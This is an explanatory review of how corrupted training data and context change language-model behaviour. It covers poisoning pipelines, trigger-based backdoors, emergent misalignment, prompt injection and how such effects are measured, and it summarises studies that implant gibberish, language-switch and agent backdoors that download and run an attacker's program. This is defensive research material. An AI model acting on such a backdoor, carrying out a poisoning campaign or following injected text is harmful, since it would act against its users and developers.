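# How small amounts of corrupted data or context change the behaviour of language models

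## Where corrupted text enters a language model

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software behind chatbots, coding assistants and AI search summaries generates text by repeatedly picking a token, appending it to the text and running the prediction again.

A language model's predictions depend on its training data and its context. The training data determine the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. The context is all the text the model receives before it answers, including instructions, conversation, retrieved documents and tool outputs. Both can contain mistakes, falsehoods or deliberate sabotage, and experiments have found that small amounts of such text can change a model's behaviour.

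### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge, mostly web-scraped corpus. Training software compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually follow in the text, then adjusts the weights to make those tokens more probable. In symbols, it lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the corpus, where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token xₜ. This formula does not measure whether the text is true, so training on a page that gives the wrong dose of a medicine makes the model more likely to predict that dose.

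Most developers keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation, publishes the data for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 76.1 percent of it. Academic PDFs made up 13.6 percent, program code 6.9 percent, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04 percent.

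The team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules about spam, length, stray symbols and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each document by its similarity to collections of good explanations and chats, and the team repeated high-scoring documents in the final mix. These checks cover only form, language, duplication, topic and style, so a fluent page of falsehoods can pass them all. If it scores well, the model may train on it several times.

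Anyone who can publish a web page can therefore contribute to pretraining, as the AI company Anthropic notes in its account of the risk. Some people do so to cause damage. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign that asks website owners to hide links to faulty code in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. When the campaign began in January 2026, it was unclear how many owners had joined and how much of the code got past the companies' filters.

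Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker can ensure that many popular datasets include a corrupted page, whereas someone who publishes one usually cannot tell whether it will be included. Some datasets are lists of web addresses whose contents each user downloads later. An attacker can buy an address after its owner stops paying for it, and then choose what users download. Other datasets are periodic snapshots of pages that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Editors there undo most vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before they do so permanently keeps the vandalised version.

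The address lists in that study mostly point to images, so the snapshot problem matters more for text models, because developers get both Wikipedia and Common Crawl as snapshots. Carlini and colleagues searched two of the image datasets for signs that anyone had bought lapsed addresses to corrupt the data, and found none. They warned the maintainers of ten datasets, and six then adopted checks that detect altered files.

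Pretraining text can also come from another language model. According to *It's All Training* (2026), developers now add rephrased web pages and worked solutions from models such as DeepSeek's R1. This text can contain unchecked errors, and repeated training on model output can reduce the variety of what later models write, an effect known as model collapse. The same work describes a synthetic dataset of almost 80 billion tokens generated from 58,000 Wikipedia articles. That is roughly 1.4 million tokens per article, so a single mistake in an article could be repeated many times.

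### Fine-tuning, preferences and rewards

A model that has only been pretrained continues a text in whatever way the text suggests. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further, in stages that use much less data. Olmo 3 first goes through "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then through a shorter stage that prepares it for long documents.

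Fine-tuning, which comes next, trains an existing model further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a prompt with an answer for the model to imitate. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.25 million of these examples for the larger of their two reasoning models. Some of the prompts came from real users' chats, and two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers. Answers in ordinary conversation have no tests to check them, but for a large part of the programming examples the team ran tests and threw out the answers that failed. Another model, GPT-4.1, had written those tests, though.

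Many developers also buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than the feasibility of poisoning data through the web.

Training on preferences uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. A common alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a "reward model" to predict which answer people would prefer, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In both methods, whoever marks the pairs can mark them wrongly. Souly and colleagues cite an attack by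 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, who planted a hidden behaviour by corrupting the data used to train a reward model.

The last stage of Olmo 3's training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model, rather than an outside author, writes answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more probable. The weak points are the problems and the checker, since a faulty test can reward wrong answers.

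### The context

Once a model is in use, its weights usually stay fixed and only the context changes between requests. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can process at once, which for Olmo 3 is about 65,000 tokens.

A model can pick up a task from the context alone. If a prompt shows four film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a fifth with no label, a capable model will usually supply a fitting one. Researchers call this in-context learning, meaning that examples in the context change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. A model can also continue the pattern when the examples are bad, such as wrong labels or rude sample answers.

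Users write part of the context, and the company that runs the service writes another part, usually a "system prompt" of standing instructions. Much of the rest comes from people neither of them knows. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, describe how this text enters when a model can use tools. The context lists and describes the available tools, such as a web search or a calendar. To use one, the model writes a structured request. Ordinary software carries out the request and places the result in the context, and the model continues from there, perhaps with another request. An AI agent working on a long task may repeat this process many times, and each repetition can bring in a web page, an email or a file that a stranger wrote.

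Instructions and retrieved material sit in the same context as one sequence of tokens. Villa and colleagues explain that the attention mechanism, through which each token's representation draws on other tokens, does not separate commands from data. A model can therefore follow a sentence in a web page as if it were an instruction, which is the basis of prompt injection. Retrieved text can also mislead without containing instructions. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), members of a Reddit group with 46,000 followers post false stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them, and DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies, a case also covered in Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. Because a search summary draws on pages found when the user asks a question, such a falsehood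 can reach readers without the model being trained on it.

The remaining source of corrupted text is the model itself. Each token it produces joins the context and influences every token after it. If the model makes a mistake in the second line of a calculation, it uses that line as evidence for the third, and nothing marks the line as wrong.

A piece of text makes up a much larger share of a model's context than it would of the pretraining data. A document of 1,700 tokens is about one part in 3.5 billion of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, but about one part in forty of a full context window. Text in the context stops influencing the model once it leaves the context, whereas a change to the weights affects every user of the model until someone trains it out.

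### Kinds of corruption and kinds of effect

Corrupted text can be wrong in several ways. *Random noise* contains errors in no particular direction, such as characters garbled when software extracts text from a PDF, or labels that a careless annotator picked at random. *False or harmful content*, such as a false report of someone's death, code with a security hole, or an answer that helps with a crime, is wrong in a specific way. *Content tied to a trigger* pairs an unwanted behaviour with a feature of the input, called the trigger, such as a rare phrase or a particular format. A model that learns to show the behaviour only when the trigger is present has a backdoor.

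Villa and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who inserts bomb-making instructions into many web pages that give the recipe for a Swiss dish. A model trained on those pages may give the instructions in response to a harmless request for the recipe, and behave normally on everything else.

The term "poisoned example" covers any training example that is wrong or harmful, or that someone made to give the model an unwanted behaviour. An example can be poisoned without an attacker, since noise and falsehoods often get into web text by accident, although a trigger usually takes planning.

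The effects differ too. A model may make more mistakes on all sorts of tasks, which ordinary tests will reveal. It may acquire a hidden behaviour, which ordinary tests will probably miss because the testers do not know the trigger. Or its behaviour may change broadly, on subjects that the bad examples did not cover. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model that was shown only a narrow kind of bad example behaves in broadly harmful or deceptive ways.

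The kind of corruption does not reliably predict the kind of effect. Attackers design triggers to produce hidden behaviours, and enough noise will reduce output quality, but false or harmful content can reduce quality, change behaviour broadly, or do both. A developer who tests for only one effect may therefore miss the corruption.

### Why large models seemed safe

Until recently, most researchers expected the volume of training data to protect large models. This was partly because pretraining minimises the average loss over the whole corpus, so a fixed set of bad documents counts for less as the corpus grows. Researchers studying poisoned pretraining data therefore expressed the amount as a poison rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned. They typically assumed a rate of 0.1 percent.

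Larger models also train on more text. A common rule of thumb, from research on DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is to use 20 tokens per parameter (weight). By this rule, a model with 600 million parameters needs 12 billion tokens, and 0.1 percent of that is about 7,000 documents of 1,680 tokens, the average length of the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used. The same share is about 155,000 documents for a model with 13 billion parameters, and about 3.5 million for a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. An attacker might be able to plant 7,000 documents, but planting 3.5 million looked infeasible, so the danger seemed to shrink as models grew.

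Carlini and colleagues write that developers accepted uncurated web data because neural networks tolerate large amounts of random label noise, and some noise even helps them on unfamiliar inputs. A plausible reason is that random errors pull the weights in many directions, so their effects largely cancel out.

The effects of poisoned examples need not cancel out, because an attacker can design them all to push the model towards the same behaviour. Carlini and colleagues noted that minute amounts of this adversarial noise were enough to cause targeted mistakes. The arithmetic is also incomplete because the effect of an example doesn't depend only on its share of the data. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean text. In their experiments, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a simple backdoor, whether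 the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion.

If a small percentage of corrupted text no longer guarantees safety, developers need to know how much is enough to change a model's behaviour, at each stage where text enters and for each kind of effect. They also need to know whether training can remove this sensitivity to small amounts of corruption. It may not be able to, because the sensitivity may come from the models' ability to learn from a few examples, which people value.

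## How the sensitivity is measured

How sensitive a model appears to be to corrupted text depends partly on how researchers measure the amount of corruption and the change in behaviour. They usually plot the strength of the unwanted behaviour against the amount of corruption, which gives a dose-response curve. To produce the curve, they train copies of a model on datasets with different amounts of corruption, or give one model contexts with different amounts of corruption, and run the same test each time.

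Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to one such curve. They had fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them. In their formula, the share of triggered requests that the model obeys is

S = 0.86 / n^x, with x = 0.86^β,

where n is the number of fine-tuning examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. For a dataset of 1,000 examples, this gives 0.1 percent with no poisoned examples, 19 percent with 10, 61 percent with 20 and 80 percent with 30, after which the curve levels off at 86 percent. A few extra examples therefore matter most in the steep middle of the curve. The dose that gives a 50 percent success rate is a convenient number for comparing curves. Here it is about 17 poisoned examples, and it rises only to about 20 if the dataset grows to 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that many formulas could fit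 their data, so these numbers may not hold outside the range they tested.

### The dose

Researchers state the dose of corrupted training data as a poison rate, a poison count or a number of tokens. One formula connects them:

poison rate = poison count × average tokens per poisoned document / total training tokens.

The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments averaged about 1,680 tokens each, or about 420,000 in total. That is 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion tokens used to train their 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035 percent of the 12 billion used for their 600-million-parameter model. Both models received the same number of these documents, but the rate was about 22 times as high for the smaller model.

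Document counts have a weakness too, because documents differ in length. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied agents that operate a computer by typing commands. One of their doses was 2,500 documents, or 0.0005 percent of 100 billion tokens, which is 500,000 tokens in all and 200 per document. That is ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues' dose of 250, but only about a fifth more tokens. Even token counts are not fully comparable, since some of the tokens in a poisoned document may be harmless. For example, Souly and colleagues' documents began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text.

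Raising the poison rate in a dataset of fixed size also raises the number of poisoned examples, so researchers cannot tell which of the two matters. To separate them, researchers have to change the amount of clean data while keeping the poisoned examples fixed. Souly and colleagues did this in pretraining by using half, all or twice the recommended amount of text for their two smaller models, and in fine-tuning by varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

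The effect of a given dose also depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. When Souly and colleagues raised a learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16 while fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 percent success fell from 90 to 20. A claim that 20 examples are enough therefore holds only for particular settings.

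For corruption in the context, the dose is usually the number of bad examples or passages in the prompt. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro between 2 and 64 examples of reckless financial advice. The misalignment rate on other questions was 40.6 percent with two examples and 7.8 percent with 64, so a dose-response curve can fall as well as rise. But they do not attribute the fall to the number of examples, because the longer prompts also contained different examples and more text, and this test used only one set of examples.

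### Hidden behaviours

The main measure for a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts containing the trigger that produce the unwanted behaviour. A high rate alone does not show that the model has learned a backdoor. For example, a model that answered every prompt in German would score 100 percent on a test for a backdoor that switches the language from English to German.

Souly and colleagues add two measures. *Clean accuracy* is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the behaviour does not appear. *Near-trigger accuracy* is the same share for prompts that contain a phrase resembling the trigger. Neither measures whether the answers are correct. One of their fine-tuned models obeyed 96 percent of harmful requests with the trigger and none without it. But its near-trigger accuracy was 93 percent, so it also obeyed 7 percent of harmful requests with a similar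 phrase.

Some behaviours are a matter of degree. In their pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues tried to make models produce gibberish after a trigger, and measured this by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p over the tokens),

where p is the probability that a model assigns to each token. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test texts with and without the trigger, and subtracted the perplexity of the normal continuations from that of the triggered ones. They counted a gap above 50 as a successful attack because the text was noticeably degraded at that point. The cut-off is a judgement, but the successful attacks in their main experiments ended with gaps above 200, so a somewhat different cut-off would not have changed their conclusion.

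A useful test behaviour must also be rare in a clean model. Souly and colleagues could not use compliance with harmful requests as the test behaviour during pretraining, because a model without safety training often continues harmful text anyway. Gibberish and sudden switches to German are less worrying, but a clean model almost never produces them.

Hu and colleagues used software to search each output for a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. This method is objective and takes little computation, but it could count commands that would not work. They had another language model check a sample of the matches from their more effective attack. It classified 98.5 percent as able to run as written for one type of trigger and 93.7 percent for the other.

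### Misalignment scores

Emergent misalignment has no fixed output to search for, so researchers ask open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and have another language model grade the answers. Liu and colleagues used 64 questions and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. The judge gave each answer an alignment score and a coherence score, both from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence score was at least 50. The misalignment rate is the share of all answers that counted as misaligned.

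The coherence cut-off keeps garbled text from counting as harmful intent, but researchers differ on how to count the answers it rejects. Liu and colleagues keep them in the total and count them as not misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) uses the same alignment cut-off but removes incoherent answers from the total. One version of its test also raises the coherence cut-off from 50 to 99.

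These details can change the result several-fold. In one test, Liu and colleagues collected 256 answers from Gemini after a search tool had put a mixture of harmful and harmless documents in its context, along with an instruction to continue their style. The judge rejected 102 answers as incoherent. The same 256 answers give three different rates:

| What counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
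| Misaligned and coherent answers, out of all answers | 7 / 256 | 2.7% |
| Misaligned and coherent answers, out of coherent answers | 7 / 154 | 4.5% |
| All answers with a low alignment score, out of all answers | 33 / 256 | 12.9% |

The middle rate can mislead when corruption also makes a model less coherent. If harmless answers become garbled and drop out of the total, the rate rises even though the model gives no more misaligned answers than before.

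### Tries, averages and cues

Success rates also depend on how many tries researchers allow. If a prompt has a chance p of producing the behaviour on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 8 percent and k at 32, this is 1 − 0.92^32, or about 93 percent. Two reports on the same model could therefore give success rates of 8 percent and 93 percent.

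Hu and colleagues report Pass@1, the success rate per try, and Pass@32, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 tries. They argue that Pass@32 suits the threat they study because an agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Pass@1 is the relevant measure of risk in a single encounter.

Pass@1 and Pass@32 are both needed because the chance of success varies between prompts. In one of Hu and colleagues' runs with a rare string as the trigger, Pass@1 was 4.0 percent and Pass@32 was 20.0 percent. If every prompt had had a 4.0 percent chance per try, Pass@32 would have been about 73 percent. Instead, the agent produced the command on about one try in five for a fifth of the prompts, and never for the rest.

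Control prompts need as many tries as prompts with the trigger. When Hu and colleagues replaced the trigger with a neutral identifier, their agents produced the command in at most 0.06 percent of tries, but at least once on up to 1.0 percent of prompts. Comparing a Pass@32 rate with the trigger to a Pass@1 rate without it would therefore exaggerate the trigger's effect.

Averaging over questions also hides differences between them. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the average misalignment rate over eight questions was 8.0 percent, and three questions with rates of 30.4, 16.5 and 14.4 percent accounted for nearly all of it. The same model could have looked far safer or far worse with a different choice of eight questions. As Dubiński and colleagues increased the share of insecure code in the fine-tuning data, the average rate rose steadily, but on some questions the rate peaked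 at a middle share and then fell, and on others it jumped at a certain share. They trained six models at each of three key shares and concluded that chance did not explain the peaks.

A test can also miss the behaviour if its prompts lack the necessary cue, so a low score on standard questions is weak evidence that a dose of corrupted data is harmless. Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o models gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of plain questions, even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the fine-tuning data. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate at that dose was 25.0 percent.

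### Controls

To attribute a change to corrupted data, researchers need to compare the model with a clean one that went through the same training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and its score on a school science test fell from 95 to 75 percent. Fine-tuning itself had lowered the score, since a model they fine-tuned on 1,000 examples with no poison scored 50 percent. The scores fell partly because the models had stopped answering multiple-choice questions with a letter.

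The clean and corrupted models should also train for the same number of steps. A step adjusts the weights once, using a batch of examples. If researchers add poisoned examples to an otherwise unchanged dataset, the corrupted model trains for longer, and the extra training may cause some of the difference between the models. The result also depends on how the poisoned examples are spread across the steps. Souly and colleagues found that models needed more poisoned examples when each poisoned batch contained many of them. They suggest that a model needs to train on poisoned examples in a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour.

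Researchers comparing models of different sizes must decide how much clean data to give each one. Hu and colleagues trained all the models in their main experiments on 100 billion tokens, so at a given poison rate the amounts of poison and clean text were the same for every model size. Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean text, so comparing their model sizes mixes the effect of size with the effect of the extra text.

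Experiments that put harmful text in a model's context need to compare it with neutral text of the same length, because length alone could affect the answers. Liu and colleagues first compared harmful snippets of about 33 words with safe ones of only 17 or 18. They then rewrote each safe snippet to be within two words of the length of its harmful counterpart and repeated the test. The safe snippets still produced no misaligned answers.

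Results can differ greatly between training runs by chance, so researchers repeat a run with several random seeds, numbers that fix random choices such as the order of the data. Three of Hu and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter agents, which differed only in their seeds, had Pass@32 rates ranging from 24.4 to 83.5 percent. At their lowest doses they could run only one seed each, and the attack succeeded slightly more often with 2,500 poisoned documents than with 50,000, which they attributed to noise. The result of a single run at a given dose could therefore be far from typical.

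Collecting many answers from one model does not solve this problem, because answers to the same question, or after the same bad examples, tend to be similar. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated their main experiment with ten separate sets of bad examples. In all ten sets, the misalignment rate was higher when harmful advice was presented as the assistant's earlier answers than when the same advice was presented as quoted documents. If the presentation made no difference, the chance of all ten sets showing a difference in the same direction would be 2 in 1,024, or about 0.2 percent.

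A measured rate of zero is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues saw no misaligned answers among 105, but gave 3.5 percent as the upper limit of the plausible range.

### Checking the model judge

A model judge makes mistakes, so its scores need to be checked against human ratings. Liu and colleagues drew 320 answers from their main experiment, 80 from each of four conditions. The conditions combined two topics, finance and extreme sports, with the two ways of presenting the bad advice. Two people rated every answer without knowing its condition or the judge's score, and a third settled their six disagreements.

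The two raters agreed on 98.1 percent of the answers. Raw agreement can be flattering when most answers are harmless, because two people who labelled answers at random, each with their own overall rate of "misaligned" labels, would have agreed about 75 percent of the time here. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.924 between the raters and 0.871 between the judge and the final human labels.

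The judge flagged 40 of the 47 answers that people had marked as misaligned, a sensitivity of 85.1 percent. It correctly passed 270 of the 273 other answers, a specificity of 98.9 percent. This is good enough for the large differences in the main experiment but less reassuring for very small effects, because a judge that wrongly flags 1.1 percent of harmless answers will give a perfectly aligned model a misalignment rate of about 1 percent. A rate that low is hard to interpret unless the same judge has also scored a clean model.

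The judge did worse in a second check, in which one person rated 80 answers from Liu and colleagues' other experiments. Some of these experiments used prompts that told the model to continue the bad behaviour. The person agreed that all 14 answers the judge had flagged were misaligned, but found 20 more. Of the 11 answers that Gemini gave after an instruction to continue, the person marked all as misaligned and the judge flagged only two. The sample deliberately included hard cases, so it does not give the judge's overall error rate, but it shows that a judge can do well on one kind of answer and badly on another. A judge that missed more answers in the control conditions would overstate the effects, but here all the missed answers came from conditions meant to cause misalignment, so the judge understated them.

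Agreement between several model judges cannot replace human ratings, because the models may all make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues found close agreement among Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o on 154 answers, but they note that this measures only consistency.

### Questions to ask

These questions help in judging any claim that a small dose changed a model:

- How large is the dose as a rate, as a count and in tokens?
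- Did the researchers vary the clean data separately from the corrupted data?
- How many tries did each prompt get, and which answers did they leave out of the total?
- How often did the behaviour appear without the trigger, or with a lookalike?
- Did some of the test prompts resemble the corrupted examples?
- How did a clean model with the same amount of training score?
- How much did the result vary between seeds, questions and sets of examples?
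- If a model graded the answers, did people check its grades in every condition?

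## How many poisoned documents implant a hidden behaviour in pretraining

The first experiments that poisoned a chatbot's pretraining from scratch measured the amount of poisoned data as a share of the whole. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then turned each model into a chatbot with fine-tuning and preference training on clean data, and tested whether the planted behaviour survived.

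Three of the four behaviours tested survived. With the trigger in the prompt, poisoned chatbots answered up to 100 percent of requests with gibberish. A second trigger made models repeat the text of their prompt, which could expose confidential instructions. In the third behaviour, which needed no trigger, models leaned towards a product or a false fact that the poisoned documents favoured. The fourth, obeying harmful requests after a trigger, did not survive. The poisoned chatbots were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent.

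Zhang and colleagues then reduced the share of poisoned data tenfold at a time for gibberish, their most effective attack. A rate of 0.01 percent worked about as well as 0.1 percent, and 0.001 percent still had a clear effect after the clean training. But every model had trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001 percent always meant 1 million poisoned tokens. The experiment therefore could not show whether the share or the total amount of poisoned data mattered.

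### A near-constant number of documents

Souly and colleagues separated the number of poisoned documents from their share of the training data by giving larger models more clean text while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the recommended 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They trained each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents placed at random points in training, using three random seeds per setting, which made 72 models in total. The poisoned documents again taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

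The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model did when given its recommended amount. For the two smallest models, increasing the clean text from half to twice the recommended amount also made little difference.

The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models. Halfway through training, a model of any size has processed about half of its poisoned documents, but a larger model has processed much more clean text. With 500 poisoned documents, the ranges of results across random seeds overlapped for all model sizes throughout training. The strength of the backdoor therefore tracked the number of poisoned documents processed so far rather than their share of the data. A plausible reason is that clean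 text almost never contains the trigger, so more of it does little to correct what the model has learned about it.

Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with a threshold of this size. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the threshold for gibberish lay between 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) and 250 documents (about 420,000 tokens). Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect with 1 million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different documents and Zhang and colleagues tested their models only after clean fine-tuning.

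### Rate, density and order

Gibberish is an unusually simple behaviour because the model only has to stop producing sensible text. So Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German, which requires the text to be coherent. To save computation, they resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model, from a published checkpoint (a saved copy) taken halfway through its original training. They used poison rates from 0.1 to 5 percent. Models that had trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the poison rate.

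The team then put poisoned examples in every training batch, every second batch or every fifth, and filled 10, 25 or 50 percent of each poisoned batch with them. The spacing between poisoned batches hardly mattered, but when each poisoned batch contained more poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the hidden behaviour.

Souly and colleagues hypothesise that a model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps (one adjustment of the weights per batch) on poisoned data. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 examples, so about 1,000 poisoned examples are spread over two batches at a density of 50 percent but ten batches at 10 percent. The lower density therefore gives the model more adjustments towards the unwanted behaviour, each calculated from the errors that remain after the previous one. The team left the hypothesis for others to test. The distinction between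 examples and steps would matter little in a real attack on pretraining, because a few hundred documents scattered over a huge corpus would nearly all fall in different batches, giving almost every document its own step.

The amount of clean text before the poison made no clear difference to the attack's success in pretraining. Souly and colleagues took Pythia checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and just before the end, and trained each on batches containing only poisoned examples. At the same learning rate, all three had a high attack success rate after four batches.

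The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. As the previous section showed, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct needed only a few more poisoned examples when the clean data grew a hundredfold. Souly and colleagues also taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80 percent success, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

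These results apply to poison mixed evenly into the fine-tuning data. When the Llama model trained on all its clean examples first, 20 poisoned examples at the end were too few to implant the backdoor, but 100 or more worked. Implanting the backdoor also took more poison after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. Earlier clean training gave some protection, unlike in the Pythia experiments. Souly and colleagues had no good explanation for this.

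The backdoors were hard to notice in ordinary use. On eight standard tests, a poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original. At first, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes also caused a switch to German, but a little more clean training mostly stopped this. Clean training after the poison can therefore make a backdoor more precise and harder to discover by accident before removing it.

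### Backdoors in agents

In a harder test, Hu and colleagues tried to implant a backdoor that would make an agent run a harmful command on a user's computer and would survive all the training that turns a pretrained model into an agent. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The main poison rate was 0.1 percent, or about 500,000 short documents. They then applied fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, all with clean data.

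They compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path that contained a particular company's name. Such a path could already exist on the victim's computer, so the attacker would not need to plant anything after training.

The table gives the results after all the clean training, averaged over three seeds. "In 32 tries" counts prompts with at least one success (Pass@32), with the lowest and highest results across seeds in brackets.

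| Model size | Ordinary trigger, in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, per try | Rare trigger, in 32 tries | Rare trigger, per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

Clean fine-tuning strengthened the backdoor, so a developer who tested the model only after pretraining would have underestimated the danger. With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate in 32 tries was 30.2 percent after pretraining, 92.0 percent after fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after preference training and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. With the rare trigger, the rates at the same stages were 0.4, 13.1, 13.8 and 10.5 percent. Hu and colleagues explain that a pretrained model has not yet learned the test's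 conversation format. Fine-tuning teaches it to answer requests with commands, and the association from pretraining can then affect which command it gives.

The gap between the triggers is almost ninefold for the largest model. The models learned a pattern that covered any file path with the company's name, not just the paths in the poisoned documents. After fine-tuning, the success rate was 92.0 percent on new paths and 92.2 percent on familiar ones.

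The two tests also differed in the kind of request. The prompts with the rare string asked for unrelated jobs such as checking files, and Hu and colleagues had removed requests to download or install anything. The prompts with the ordinary trigger asked the agent to set something up, and downloading and running a program is a more natural response to that. Clean models never produced the attacker's command on either set of prompts, so the poison was necessary. But the controls without a trigger were general command-line tasks, not set-up requests with another company's name in the path, so the kind of request may explain part of the gap.

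The content of the documents mattered as much as their number. The table shows results for the more effective of two styles of poisoned document. With the same dose of the other style, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was only 3.2 percent for the ordinary trigger and 0.0 percent for the rare one.

Lower doses sharply weakened the attack when Hu and colleagues tested them on the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger, using one seed per dose. The success rate within 32 tries was 20.0 percent at a poison rate of 0.1 percent, 0.8 percent at 0.01 percent, and 1.4 percent at 0.0005 percent (2,500 documents). It was zero without the trigger. Cutting the poison rate from 0.1 to 0.01 percent reduced the success rate per try about a hundredfold, from 4.0 to 0.04 percent. In further runs with 250 documents, the agents never produced the command at any model size tested,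 with either trigger.

### Does vulnerability grow with model size?

Souly and colleagues found that it took about the same number of poisoned documents to implant a backdoor in models of all sizes, while Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. Both findings can be true, because only Souly and colleagues gave their larger models more clean text. They suggest that if size strengthens a backdoor and extra clean text weakens it slightly, the two effects could roughly cancel out.

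Hu and colleagues also trained a few models as Souly and colleagues did, with more clean text for larger models and a fixed number of poisoned documents. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the success rates in 32 tries were 0.6 percent for the smallest model, 20.8 percent for the middle one and 0.8 percent for the largest. Each of these runs used one seed, and the middle model's rate was higher than any of the three seeds at that size reached with ten times as many poisoned documents. Results vary too much between runs to show whether a constant number of documents is enough for this kind of backdoor.

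If a constant number of poisoned documents is enough to implant a hidden behaviour, that number is far above 250. Document length does not explain this, because 2,500 of Hu and colleagues' short documents contain slightly more tokens than Souly and colleagues' 250. After all the clean training, those 2,500 documents gave a success rate of at most 1.7 percent in 32 tries, wherever the team put the trigger in the prompt.

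Several differences between the studies could explain this. Hu and colleagues' models still had to produce one exact command after three stages of clean training, in a conversation format that none of the poisoned documents used. Souly and colleagues' models could produce any gibberish, and they were tested on plain text like that in the poisoned documents, with no other training in between. The experiments do not show how much each difference contributed.

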